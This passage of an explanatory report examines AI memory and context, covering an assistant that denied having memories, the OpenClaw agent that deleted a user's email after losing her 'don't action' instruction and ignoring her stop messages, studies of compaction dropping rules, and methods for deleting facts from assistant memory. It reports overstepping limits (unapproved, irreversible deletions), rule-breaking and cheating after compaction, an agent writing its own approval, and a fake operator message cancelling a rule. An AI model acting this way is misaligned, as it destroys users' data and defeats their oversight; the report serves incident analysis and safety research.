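Xu and colleagues accept that a model can reason well with its notes, but argue that it loses this ability when the system withholds the text. Clark and Chalmers could agree and still call the note a belief, since Otto would also lose the address if someone took his notebook. The memo argument shows that the information isn't part of the model, but leaves open whether it is part of the larger system. For an engineer, the difference is that correcting a memo requires editing a file, while correcting a false belief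 in the weights requires retraining or editing the model.

### An assistant that denied having memories

In August 2026, a developer published a case in which an assistant denied having any memories although its prompt contained some. The case is one user's observation of a system the developer had built around a commercial model, but the evidence is unusually good because the developer saves the full context of every call.

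On August 22, the developer told the assistant about completing a course on AI safety. The assistant replied that it hadn't known this and had no memory of earlier conversations. Yet its context included a sentence the developer had written about the course on August 16, in a block labelled as relevant memories. About twenty hours later, during a scheduled run with no user present, the same system mentioned its retrieved memories and noted that it and the developer had discussed something in them before.

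The developer searched for similar denials in 88 calls that contained memories. The search found two matches, one of which proved to be a false alarm when read. The developer didn't measure how many denials the search might have missed, so one in 88 is a minimum for those calls and is weak evidence about other systems. For comparison, the developer cites a 2026 study by Yuan, Su and Yao, in which answers contradicted retrieved memories for 0.4% to 1.4% of questions. That study did not measure how often a system denies having any memories.

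The developer considers four explanations. The model may have overlooked a block at the end of a long context, or it may not have classed inserted text as its own memory. It may have produced a stock phrase, which the developer had invited by adding "I don't know if you knew that". Or it may have deliberately hidden what it knew, which the developer thinks is the least supported of the four. Moving the block would help test the first explanation and renaming it would help test the second, but the developer has not yet found a design that cleanly separates them.

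The developer ran experiments on a related question using the open model Qwen3-8B. In an exploratory study, a planted record shifted the model's answer towards the record in 273 of 300 items. It reversed the answer only when the shift was larger than the model's initial preference for the other answer. A note can therefore influence a model without the model adopting the note's answer, and a test that counts only reversed answers would miss that influence.

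The developer fixed the method for a second study in advance. The record stayed the same, but a rule beside it changed so that the two either agreed or conflicted. A probe on the model's activations distinguished agreement from conflict with 85.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. However, it also scored 61.5% when only an unrelated rule changed, so it was partly detecting something other than that conflict. The probe did well on six of the eight rules tested and came close to chance on the other two, the same two where the record failed to change the model's behaviour. None of this explains the August denial, which involved a different model and a different kind of error.

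"I didn't know" counts against calling the note a belief by Clark and Chalmers's standard. But Inga wouldn't lose her belief about the museum because of a single lapse, and the assistant used its memories on another occasion. The case is stronger evidence against relying on what a system reports about its own memory, because the sentence had been stored, retrieved, and placed in the context, yet the reply contradicted it.

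### If a belief has no location

On another view, a system believes that the user is allergic to nuts if its behaviour as a whole fits that description, so it may be a mistake to look for the belief in the note, the weights or any other part. Adams and Aizawa attribute a version of this view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who at least sometimes suggests that having a belief depends on someone else interpreting one's behaviour in a certain way.

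Adams and Aizawa object that if Mike has beliefs only because Ike interprets him, someone must also interpret Ike, and so on without end. If Ike is instead responding to something real in Mike, Mike's beliefs don't depend on Ike. But a belief could lack a location without depending on an interpreter. Adams and Aizawa describe a possible system whose content is spread over its total state, so that no part carries it alone, although they don't think minds work this way. Clark raises a similar possibility about decisions, asking whether the mind would disappear if no part of the brain had the final say.

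An investigator who accepts this view can still test how far the pattern extends. The assistant might name the allergy when asked but ignore it when booking a table, choosing a recipe or ordering a gift. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) notes that assessing agents depends more on what they do than on what they say. It also reports that a model's beliefs can drift as ordinary text accumulates in the context, even without hostile prompts or changes to the weights. The investigator should therefore repeat the tasks after a long conversation as well as at the start.

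Counterfactual tests also remain useful, because they can show which parts of a system a behaviour depends on even if none of those parts contains the belief. Suppose the assistant handles the allergy correctly in 18 of 20 tasks, in 11 when the profile line is removed, and in 3 when an old transcript is removed as well. The line and the transcript together account for 15 successes, and the other three may be tasks where any reasonable choice happened to be free of nuts.

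Adams and Maher's idea of responsibility suggests one more test. The investigator could tell the assistant that a doctor has ruled out the allergy, then repeat all 20 tasks. If the assistant acknowledges the news but still asks restaurants to leave out nuts, some part of the system is supplying the old information.

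## An email agent that lost its instruction

In the cases so far, stored text survived, and the question was whether it affected behaviour. An instruction can also disappear from the context during a task. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, believed this had happened when an AI agent began deleting her email in February 2026. There is little public evidence about her case, but the incident prompted controlled experiments that are more informative.

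### What happened to the inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, in her case a Mac mini, and instruct through chat apps. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." She said this workflow had worked on a "toy inbox" for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In her much larger real inbox, the agent began deleting mail without asking.

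Willison (2026) reproduces a screenshot of part of the conversation. The agent was running commands on the computer, and one included a comment about trashing "EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. When she questioned the agent afterwards, it admitted violating her instruction, apologised, and told her it had saved a hard rule in its memory that it needed approval.

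The screenshot is good evidence of the commands and the stop messages, but it doesn't establish how much mail Yue lost, and reports differ. Windows Central reports hundreds of emails, IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* refers to thousands, and Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) says the agent deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

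The explanation is Yue's own inference. She wrote that the size of the real inbox "triggered compaction" and that the agent then lost her original instruction. She may have read the summary, or relied on the timing or on the agent's own account, which would be weak evidence, as the hangman experiments showed. Many headlines stated the explanation with more certainty than Yue did. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't yet figured this part out.

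No technical account seems to have followed. The AI Incident Database entry, created in June 2026, lists one press report and no response from the developers. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session logs, full prompt transcript or vendor post-mortem are public.

### How the instruction could disappear

A large inbox can fill an agent's context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a test mailbox of 460 messages that came to about 157,000 tokens, well over the 100,000 at which they triggered compaction. OpenClaw's *Compaction* and other copies of its documentation describe what the program does when a conversation gets too long:

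1. The session nears the model's limit, or the model returns an error because the context is too long.
2. OpenClaw can first run a silent turn in which the agent saves important notes to files.
3. A summary replaces the older messages, while recent ones stay word for word.
4. OpenClaw saves the summary in the session transcript and builds the next request from the summary and the recent messages.

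The full history stays on disk, so compaction changes only what the model reads next. Yue gave her instruction before the agent read the inbox, so it was probably among the older messages when the context filled up. In that case, the instruction would reach the model only if the summary or a saved note included it.

Summaries leave little room for such details. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the summaries averaged between about 300 and 860 tokens and hardly grew when the original text grew from 10,000 tokens to 100,000.

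Which details survive a summary depends partly on their purpose. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the limits only to continue *correctly*. The task can also be inferred from the work itself. A model can infer from a list of newsletters marked for deletion that the job involves deleting newsletters, but not that the user wanted to approve the deletions first.

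A limit's position also affects whether it survives compaction. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, a limit in the last user message before compaction survived 80% of the time, compared with 57% for one in the middle and 36% for one in the first message. They attribute the difference to each limit's distance from the request to summarise, which comes at the end of the text.

Losing the limit would not fully explain what Yue's agent did. She had asked it only to *suggest* deletions, so a summary that kept this task and dropped "don't action" would still not have contained an instruction to delete anything. In an example from Wang and colleagues' experiment, the summary dropped the limit and also changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. Compaction may have changed Yue's task in a similar way.

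### An experiment modelled on the incident

For that experiment, Wang and colleagues used an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, with tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. After compaction, a scripted user sent "Keep going" or a similar message and never approved any deletion. They ran 20 sessions up to the point of compaction and continued each one with five different phrasings of the user's message, for a total of 100 continuations.

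The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of the 100 continuations. These were 2 of the 25 continuations whose summary still included the limit (8%) and 28 of the 75 whose summary did not (37%). Losing the limit therefore raised the risk of deletion, though most continuations without it still ended with no deletion.

These are not 100 independent trials, because five continuations shared each summary. The 25 continuations with the limit came from just five summaries.

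In another test with the same summaries and mailboxes, the researchers repeated the limit in the first message after compaction. Continuations with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The agent might also take "Keep going" as permission if the summary describes deletion as the task. The experiment shows that compaction can lead to unapproved deletions, but the cause in Yue's case is still unknown.

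### How often summaries drop limits

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different limits into long histories, such as an instruction never to write the user's phone number into a file. On average, 17% survived. That average includes two simple methods that kept almost none, and many of the histories joined separate conversations, which may have made an old limit look irrelevant. For GPT-5.4-mini, survival ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting.

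Salle and colleagues found that instructions survived much more often in 44 real coding sessions, with 81% of 269 user instructions still present after the next compaction. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. Yue's limit resembles the last two kinds. These figures rely on a language model's judgement of each summary, and a second judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

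Losses also build up over repeated compactions. On a programming task with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. The model writes each summary partly from the previous one, so a missing rule is rarely restored. Averaged over all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so one model's rate is a poor predictor of another's.

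In those runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why it started. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it, in which case the violation would cause the omission. If the first deletion in Yue's case came before compaction, her explanation would be wrong.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more directly whether losing a rule causes violations. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. They never broke the rule while it was in the context, but they broke it 30% of the time after compaction. When they were given no rule, they took the prohibited action 47% of the time. An experiment on one model, GLM-5.1, applied the counterfactual test to a single item in a summary. A summary without the rule led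 to violations in 60% of cases, and the same summary with the rule put back led to none.

Chen also gave models summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of trials when it used its own summaries, but in 53% when it used DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. DeepSeek's violation rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM-5.1's. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the differences are large. Someone investigating an agent's mistake may therefore need to know which model wrote the summary as well as which one acted on it.

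The compaction in this study was deliberately severe. In a separate test, raising the length limit for summaries from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88%. Compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for safety norms that models often follow without being told. The instruction to wait for approval is probably closer to the organisation-specific rules, because deleting old newsletters is normal unless the user has forbidden it.

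### Where the decision to delete might have been

Several explanations fit what Yue reported, and each would have left different evidence.

| Possible cause | What would have happened | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The summariser's omission | The summary left out the limit or turned suggestions into deletions | The summary in the session transcript |
| The model's reading of the summary | The limit was in the summary, but the model deleted mail anyway | The full context of the call that led to the first deletion |
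| Another instruction | The model followed a leftover "be proactive" line or applied permission from another account | That same context, and the instruction files as they stood that day |
| The tool permissions | The agent could delete mail without anyone's approval | The settings for the mail account and for approving commands |
| The design | The limit existed only in the conversation | The files that OpenClaw loaded at each call |

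The third possibility deserves attention because Yue had asked the agent to check this inbox "too". If the agent had permission to archive mail in her other accounts, a summary that merged the two jobs might have read "archive old mail in all accounts". That would have extended her permission to an inbox where she had withheld it.

More than one of these causes could pass the counterfactual test. Yue's mail might have been safe if the summary had included the limit, if a file had supplied it again, or if the agent had lacked permission to delete. Each cause could receive full credit for the outcome, as with two notes that are both needed for a safe booking. Someone improving the summariser and someone configuring the mail account would reasonably name different causes.

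Much of the evidence was probably on Yue's Mac mini. According to OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide to the program, the transcript's compaction entry contains the summary, the first message kept and the number of tokens before compaction. Yue could have read the text that replaced her instruction. If the summary left out her limit, a replay with the limit restored could test whether the omission changed what the agent did.

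### Why the stop messages failed

A lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's later messages. She sent them after the deletions had begun, so a summary written earlier couldn't have left them out.

OpenClaw's code suggests another explanation. The change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the program previously recognised six words as plain-language stop commands: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The word had to be the whole message, so "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't match, and neither did anything else Yue wrote in the screenshot. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters later told her a plain "stop" would have worked.

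OpenClaw would have treated her messages as ordinary ones, which may have had to wait. A copy of its documentation from spring 2026, in a project called openskynet, describes a default setting that holds new messages until the current run ends. If Yue used that setting, the model may not have received any of her messages while it was deleting mail. That would be a different failure from reading an order to stop and disobeying it. Her settings aren't public, but the transcript could show whether any of her messages reached the model before she killed the processes.

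The code change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. The version that OpenClaw (2026) released on February 25, two days after Yue's post, also recognised "do not do that". These three phrases match her messages so closely that the developers were very likely responding to the incident. A message must still match a listed phrase exactly, apart from details such as capital letters and final punctuation, so other wordings could fail.

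OpenClaw's later documentation describes a new default that adds messages to the current run when the run can accept them. The default doesn't interrupt a tool already working, but a separate setting aborts the whole run when a new message arrives.

### Keeping the rule in view

One remedy, which Chen calls constraint pinning, is to supply the rule again after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and used about 47 tokens. Placing the rule in the system message, which many programs preserve, also prevented any increase in violations. But violations of a standing instruction from the user rose by 50 percentage points.

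Wang and colleagues automated part of the process. A small model read each user message and added any lasting limits to a separate list, which the system placed after the summary. Over 90% of limits survived, and the main model complied in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice test cases.

The small model was least reliable with limits on actions, such as Yue's, and missed about 12% of them. Such a list also needs to show when a limit has ended. Yue's limit applied only until she gave approval. Wang and colleagues describe a step for adding limits but no step for removing them, so an old limit could block work that the user has since approved.

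An agent can also disobey a rule it can see, as it did in the 13 continuations where it deleted emails after a reminder. Chen's perfect result may reflect an easier test, in which the agent handled one request with a single tool call. The agent in the inbox experiment could work for hundreds of turns from a summary that might describe deletion as its job. Even pinning failed in 17% of cases when the recent context included a fake message from the system's operator cancelling the rule.

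### Requiring approval outside the model

A stricter remedy is to have a separate program block each deletion until the user approves it, whatever the summary contains. OpenClaw already had an approval system for commands, but it is unclear how Yue had configured it. OpenClaw's February 25 release notes also list fixes to that system. One stopped nested commands from bypassing the check, and another stopped the approval text from hiding part of a command.

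The check must also distinguish between harmless and harmful uses of the same tool. If a user approves a mail program by name, that approval may cover deleting messages as well as searching for them. Read-only access would prevent unwanted deletions, but it would also block deletions the user later approved. Asking the user about every message could produce hundreds of requests, which people may approve without reading.

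Yue could instead have approved one list of messages, provided the separate program checked that the agent deleted only those. That would protect her other mail but would not correct the summary, so the agent might keep trying to delete messages for the rest of the session, although she had asked only for suggestions.

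## Deleting one fact from an assistant's memory

Yue's agent may have lost an instruction she wanted it to keep. Assistants can also have the opposite problem and retain a fact that the user wants deleted. A deletion request is a good test of whether anyone knows where a system stores a piece of information, because the deletion fails if even one usable copy remains.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) tried to delete single facts from the memory of three commercial assistants in August 2026. Right after the user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, ChatGPT repeated it. The user also removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's list of saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but then mentioned it anyway because the chat history still contained it.

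Google's Gemini lets users delete individual messages. In one test, a user told it that they lived in Paris, asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums, and then deleted every message that named Paris. When the user then asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city, Gemini named Paris. The remaining replies mentioned the Seine and the Louvre, which are enough to identify the city. The test took place outside France, so the user's real location doesn't explain the answer.

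These are single demonstrations, but a larger audit supports the same conclusion. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers posed as invented people with unusual personal details, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the products disclosed, but all five still disclosed something. The memory that users could see also contained about 20% less than the products had stored, so users could not have confirmed a deletion by checking the memory page.

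Part of the trouble is that "forget" can mean several things. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between deleting a record, suppressing an answer, and removing the information's influence on later behaviour. Copilot's list showed that the record was gone, while its reply suggested that the influence was gone too.

### How one message taints another

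Ohrimenko gives an exact definition of what has to go. Let context(m) be the set of messages the model had in view when it wrote message m. A message m *taints* a later message m′ if a chain of contexts connects them:

m ∈ context(m₁), m₁ ∈ context(m₂), …, mₖ ∈ context(m′).

In the simplest case, m was in the context of m′, with nothing in between. The *dependence set* Dep(m) contains m and every message that m taints. One can compute it by starting with m, adding each message that had m in its context, and repeating this step for each message added.

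Her example has eight messages, with the user writing the odd-numbered ones and the assistant the even-numbered ones. In message 1 the user states that they live in Paris, and message 2 acknowledges it. Messages 4 and 8 contain clues to the location. Suppose the system chose these contexts:

| Reply | Messages in its context |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1, 7 |

Message 1 was in the context of messages 2, 4 and 8. None of those three was in the context of anything else, so the search ends with Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}, and message 6 can stay.

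The answer depends on what the system included in the model's context. Many chat applications include the whole conversation every time the model replies. Message 1 would then be in the context of every reply, and Dep(1) would grow to {1, 2, 4, 6, 8}, which includes everything the assistant wrote.

Showing the model only recent messages doesn't solve the problem. If it is shown the last five, message 8 is written from messages 3 to 7, without message 1. But message 4 was written with message 1 in view, and it contains the clue. Ohrimenko again gives the dependence set as {1, 2, 4, 8}, but by her definition it should also include message 6, whose window covered messages 1 to 5.

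A *provenance graph* stores these links. Each message is a point in the graph, with an arrow from every message in a context to the reply the model wrote from it. A program finds what a deletion affects by following the arrows forward from the deleted message.

### Deleting along the graph

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM around such a graph. For each new question, it searches the stored messages and gives the model at most five that are similar enough to the question, which keeps the dependence sets small. When a user deletes a message, DeLLM removes the whole dependence set.

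She tested it with two small OpenAI models on two collections. In one, 100 invented people each stated ten facts about themselves and later withdrew one. In the other, the user withdrew 40 facts about two fictional authors and kept 400 facts about 20 others. The table shows how often each system correctly answered questions about the withdrawn facts. Each cell gives the figure for gpt-4.1-nano first, then the figure for gpt-5-nano.

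| System | Personal facts, before | Personal facts, after | Author facts, before | Author facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory at all | 1% / 1.7% | 1% / 1.7% | 32.5% / 35% | 32.5% / 35% |
| Full memory, asked to forget | 100% / 100% | 96% / 98.5% | 75% / 89% | 70% / 95% |
| DeLLM | 100% / 100% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 95% / 92.5% | 27.5% / 37.5% |

Asking an ordinary assistant to forget had almost no effect. gpt-5-nano's answers even improved on the author facts it was asked to forget, perhaps because each request repeated the fact, placing it closer to the question. DeLLM's score fell to roughly that of a model that had never seen the facts. On the author facts, it scored at most 2.5 percentage points higher than that model, a difference of one question out of 40.

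DeLLM also kept nearly all of the facts the user had not withdrawn. After deletion, it answered every question about the remaining personal facts, and its accuracy on the remaining author facts rose from 83.5% to 89.3% with one model and from 76.3% to 85.3% with the other. In a test on 20 of the invented people, deleting by similarity of wording matched DeLLM's deletions only when the search was so broad that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 25.8%.

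Deleting one fact cannot remove another fact that the user typed, because a user's own messages have no parents in the graph. It can remove a reply that drew on both facts, such as a weekly plan, but the test questions did not cover such replies. The experiments also assumed that the user had identified the right message. A request such as "forget where I live" would first require a search for the message, which could introduce errors.

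### Copies the model wrote itself

Memories that an assistant derives from a message can remain after the message is deleted. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code. A week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Deleting Alice's message leaves the summary, the fact and the profile entry in place, and there may be more copies in backups and in parts of the database file that the program has marked as free but not yet overwritten.

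Ameur and colleagues measured this by having a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, write memories from five long conversations. The conversations had 2,795 turns and contained 35 invented secrets, such as door codes. The model produced 967 derived memories. The researchers then deleted the turns containing the secrets and searched the system as if they were a thief who had stolen every file and the current encryption keys. In a second run, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 2,229 memories from ten conversations with 5,953 turns and 71 secrets.

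| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, smaller model (of 35) | Secrets recovered, larger model (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each stored item | 22 | 67 |
| Keys that follow a guess at each memory's sources | 3 | 13 |
| Keys that follow the full provenance graph | 0 | 0 |

"Recovered" here includes cases where a surviving memory mentioned only the topic of the secret. But the larger model had copied 60 of the 71 secrets word for word into its memories. Encrypting each item under its own key and destroying the deleted message's key makes leftover copies of that message unreadable, but a summary of the message has its own key and stays readable.

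The researchers' system, LinEra, makes the keys depend on one another. The key of a user's message is F(S, t), where S is a master secret, t is a label for the message and F is a function that produces unpredictable keys. The key of a derived memory d with parents p₁, …, pₘ is

k(d) = H(k(p₁), …, k(pₘ), F(S, t(d))),

where H is a standard function that mixes its inputs into a new key. To delete Alice's message, the system replaces S with a version that can still compute every other message's key but not hers. Without her key it can't compute the key of the summary, and without that it can't compute the key of the profile entry. Nobody has to find the copies, and those in backups become unreadable too.

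Ameur and colleagues also tried deletion with mem0, a widely used program for giving assistants memory. The program had written 11 memories from six messages. They searched for the memories about the secrets and deleted all three matches. No live memory then mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files, partly because the program keeps a history that includes the text of deleted memories.

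### Everything in view counts as a parent

These keys protect a secret only if the graph contains every memory that the secret could have reached. When the model writes a memory, LinEra therefore records everything in the model's context as a parent of that memory, including earlier memories that a search retrieved. This requires no knowledge of how the model works, since the program that assembles the context can record what it put there. The "guess" in the table above recorded only the three items in the context that most resembled the new memory, and it missed some of the turns that had contributed to summaries.

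A short lemma justifies the broad rule. If a model's output is a function of its context, its weights and some random numbers, and the users' messages are independent of one another, then nothing outside the dependence set of a message s carries information about s. The proof is by induction, in the order the model wrote the memories. A memory outside the set has no parent inside it, so nothing the model read when writing it carried information about s, and neither does the memory itself.

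Ameur and colleagues name three limits on deletion that no storage method can remove: the model's weights may already contain the fact, other messages may also reveal it, and someone may have copied it out of the system before the deletion request.

A fact deleted from either the model's weights or its memory store can return from the other. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports tests on six models trained to forget certain facts. Connecting a memory store improved answers about those facts in five of the six. Copies can also remain outside the system. Jarin and colleagues let Gemini write emails for its user and measured a 31.9% rate of leakage from its memory to the recipient. Deleting the memory afterwards would not remove the leaked information from the recipient's inbox.

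The hardest limit to deal with could be that a reader can work out a deleted fact from other messages, because the provenance graph does not help with this. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added 456 secrets to long conversations, along with ordinary messages from which a reader could work out each secret. In one conversation, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. Other messages separately show that the company hired the firm, who owns it, who the owner is married to, and who the chief financial officer is.

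If D is the set of messages that state the secret and each S is a smallest set of other messages that together imply it, a deletion X succeeds only when

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S.

Deleting a fact requires removing every direct statement of it and breaking every combination of messages that reveals it. An average secret had about 16 such combinations. Removing the right three messages was enough to break them all, but those three were hard to find. After the researchers deleted the direct statements and everything derived from them, a model given the remaining evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. When the system also searched for related messages and deleted ten more, the range fell to 39% to 76%.

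In the case of the wife's firm, the search found and deleted two relevant messages. They supported different links in the chain, and each link had a second message to support it, so the secret could still be inferred. The relevant messages named the people and firms in the request but shared little of its wording.

The assistants retained more than their answers showed. In one configuration, after the extra deletions, the assistant answered only 7.5% of the questions through its own search, although 41.4% of the secrets could still be worked out from what it had stored. A differently worded question might retrieve the missing evidence. The researchers deliberately gave every secret a trail, so their figures do not measure how often real conversations contain one.

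### The price in lost memories

Counting everything in view as a parent also deletes memories that had nothing to do with the secret. Suppose a memory depends on f turns and users delete a random share p of all turns. The memory survives only if all f of its turns do, which happens with probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

With p = 1% and f = 4, the chance of losing the memory is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. With f = 130, it is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

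In the run with the larger model, Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 3.8% when the model wrote memories from four turns at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions with some earlier memories in view. The session memories depended on 181.5 turns on average, not 130. If they all depended on that many, the formula would give a loss of 84%. But the number varied, and memories with few sources survive far more often than those with an average number. Applying the formula to each memory separately gives 77.2%, still slightly above the measured loss.

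The table compares the two ways of writing memories. The answer score, from 0 to 100, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. It covers only questions whose evidence had not been deleted.

| | Whole sessions | Four turns at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost when 1% of turns are deleted | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories lost when 10% of turns are deleted | 99.6% | 32.7% |
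| Answer score before any deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% and rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

A memory is also harder to trace when it is written from more turns. To find where "allergic to nuts" came from, an engineer would have to check about four turns in one design and about 180 in the other. A system that must be both useful and traceable should therefore write its memories from small pieces of conversation, which also improved the answers in this test.

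That improvement may not carry over to every task. On the long collection of author facts, DeLLM, which also limits what the model sees, answered more questions correctly than a model with the full history. On shorter conversations it did worse, scoring 79% against 84% with one model and 69% against 76% with the other. Some memories are also useful because they combine distant messages. A model that reads only four turns at a time could not write a profile entry that merges the March and June news about the nut allergy.

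Narrow contexts also carry a risk if the keys don't follow the graph. The larger model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word when it read four turns at a time, compared with 60 when it read whole sessions.

Existing software may also be hard to adapt. Because mem0 shows its model the last ten messages, every memory it writes has at least those messages as parents. When Ameur and colleagues connected it to LinEra and deleted the two messages containing secrets, only 1 of 11 memories survived. In a longer test, 3 of 130 survived.

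The rule suits deletion better than explanation, because a complete deletion has to cover everything that *might* have influenced a memory, while an engineer investigating a mistake wants to know what *did*. The graph can rule out anything that was never in view, but the engineer would need a counterfactual test to tell which of the remaining items had an effect. LinEra stores the graph unencrypted, so after a deletion the engineer could still see that an item had existed and which memories the system had built on it, though not what any of them contained. DeLLM also removes the deleted messages from its graph, which protects the user's privacy better but erases that record.

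### Rebuilding after a deletion

The model can rewrite many of the lost memories from the turns that remain. In the run with the larger model, deleting 1% of turns meant rewriting the summaries of 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With four-turn pieces, the model had to reread only 57 short windows.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a general procedure for agents, which also store tool results and reusable instructions. When someone deletes or corrects an item, the system first withdraws everything derived from it. It then tries to rebuild each withdrawn item from valid material and returns it to use only if it passes a set of checks. Withdrawal comes first because the agent might otherwise act on an old item during the repair.

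In a comparison with cascade repair, six existing memory systems that do not track dependencies between stored items left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available, and over 92% of the agents' later actions still used invalid information. With cascade repair, both figures were zero. The zeros follow from the design, because the experiment gave the system a complete provenance graph and it withdrew everything the graph listed.

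Much less was restored than in Ameur and colleagues' test. After a deletion, the system restored 22.4% of the items it considered repairable in a collection of tool-use records, and 5.1% in a collection of long tasks. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only slightly more (24.6% and 5.5%). A model can summarise a session again without one of its turns, but a stored result computed from the deleted item can't be recomputed without it. After a correction, which supplies a replacement, the system restored 45.1% and 33.1%.

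When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the graph's links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and removing 5% raised that to 61.8%. One missing link can hide everything further along the chain. Links can easily go missing in practice, for instance if a tool reads the memory files directly and the program that records contexts doesn't log the read.

The same study also covers information that has gone into weights. Zhao and colleagues used an adapter, a small set of added weights, trained on tool-use records. Repairing only the stored items stopped the agent from using invalid ones but left the adapter almost unchanged, with just 12.5% of the withdrawn material suppressed. Retraining only the adapter suppressed 85.7% of that material, but 83.4% of later actions still relied on invalid stored items. Fixing both problems required both repairs.

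### Checking that a fact is gone

An assistant that gives the right answer after a deletion may have kept the fact or may have guessed it. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, separated these by running each test on a pair of agents. One received a secret code, wrote a summary and then had the original record deleted. The other went through the same steps without ever receiving the code. The measure of what remained is

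share recovered from the first agent − share recovered from the second.

When asked a single direct question, 68% of the agents that had received the code revealed it, as did 64% in a second set with unfamiliar kinds of codes. Agents that had never received the code produced none in 200 attempts for each set. The summaries in this test joined the old records, so they preserved the code. In a further experiment, no complete copy survived, but the code's three parts remained in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three different models still reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes. Removing every summary and record that the provenance graph linked to the source reduced recovery to zero.

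A system can also pass a deletion test because it would have forgotten the fact anyway. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by running each conversation twice, once with the user's request to forget and once with small talk in its place. A system got credit only if it remembered the fact in the second version. It also had to keep unrelated facts, learn similar new ones, and resist tricks, such as role play, meant to extract the old one. Across six memory systems and three models, no combination met all these conditions for more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). With some, simple tricks could still extract the fact, and others deleted far more than the user had asked.

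Even a score of zero disclosures needs to be checked against the models' replies. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the models were instructed to put their answer in one place, but the scoring program looked in another. Mistral and Phi-3 were scored as disclosing nothing, although their replies contained the deleted code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. An auditor who had saved only the scores would have reported that the deletion worked perfectly.

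## Rerunning an agent to find what caused its action

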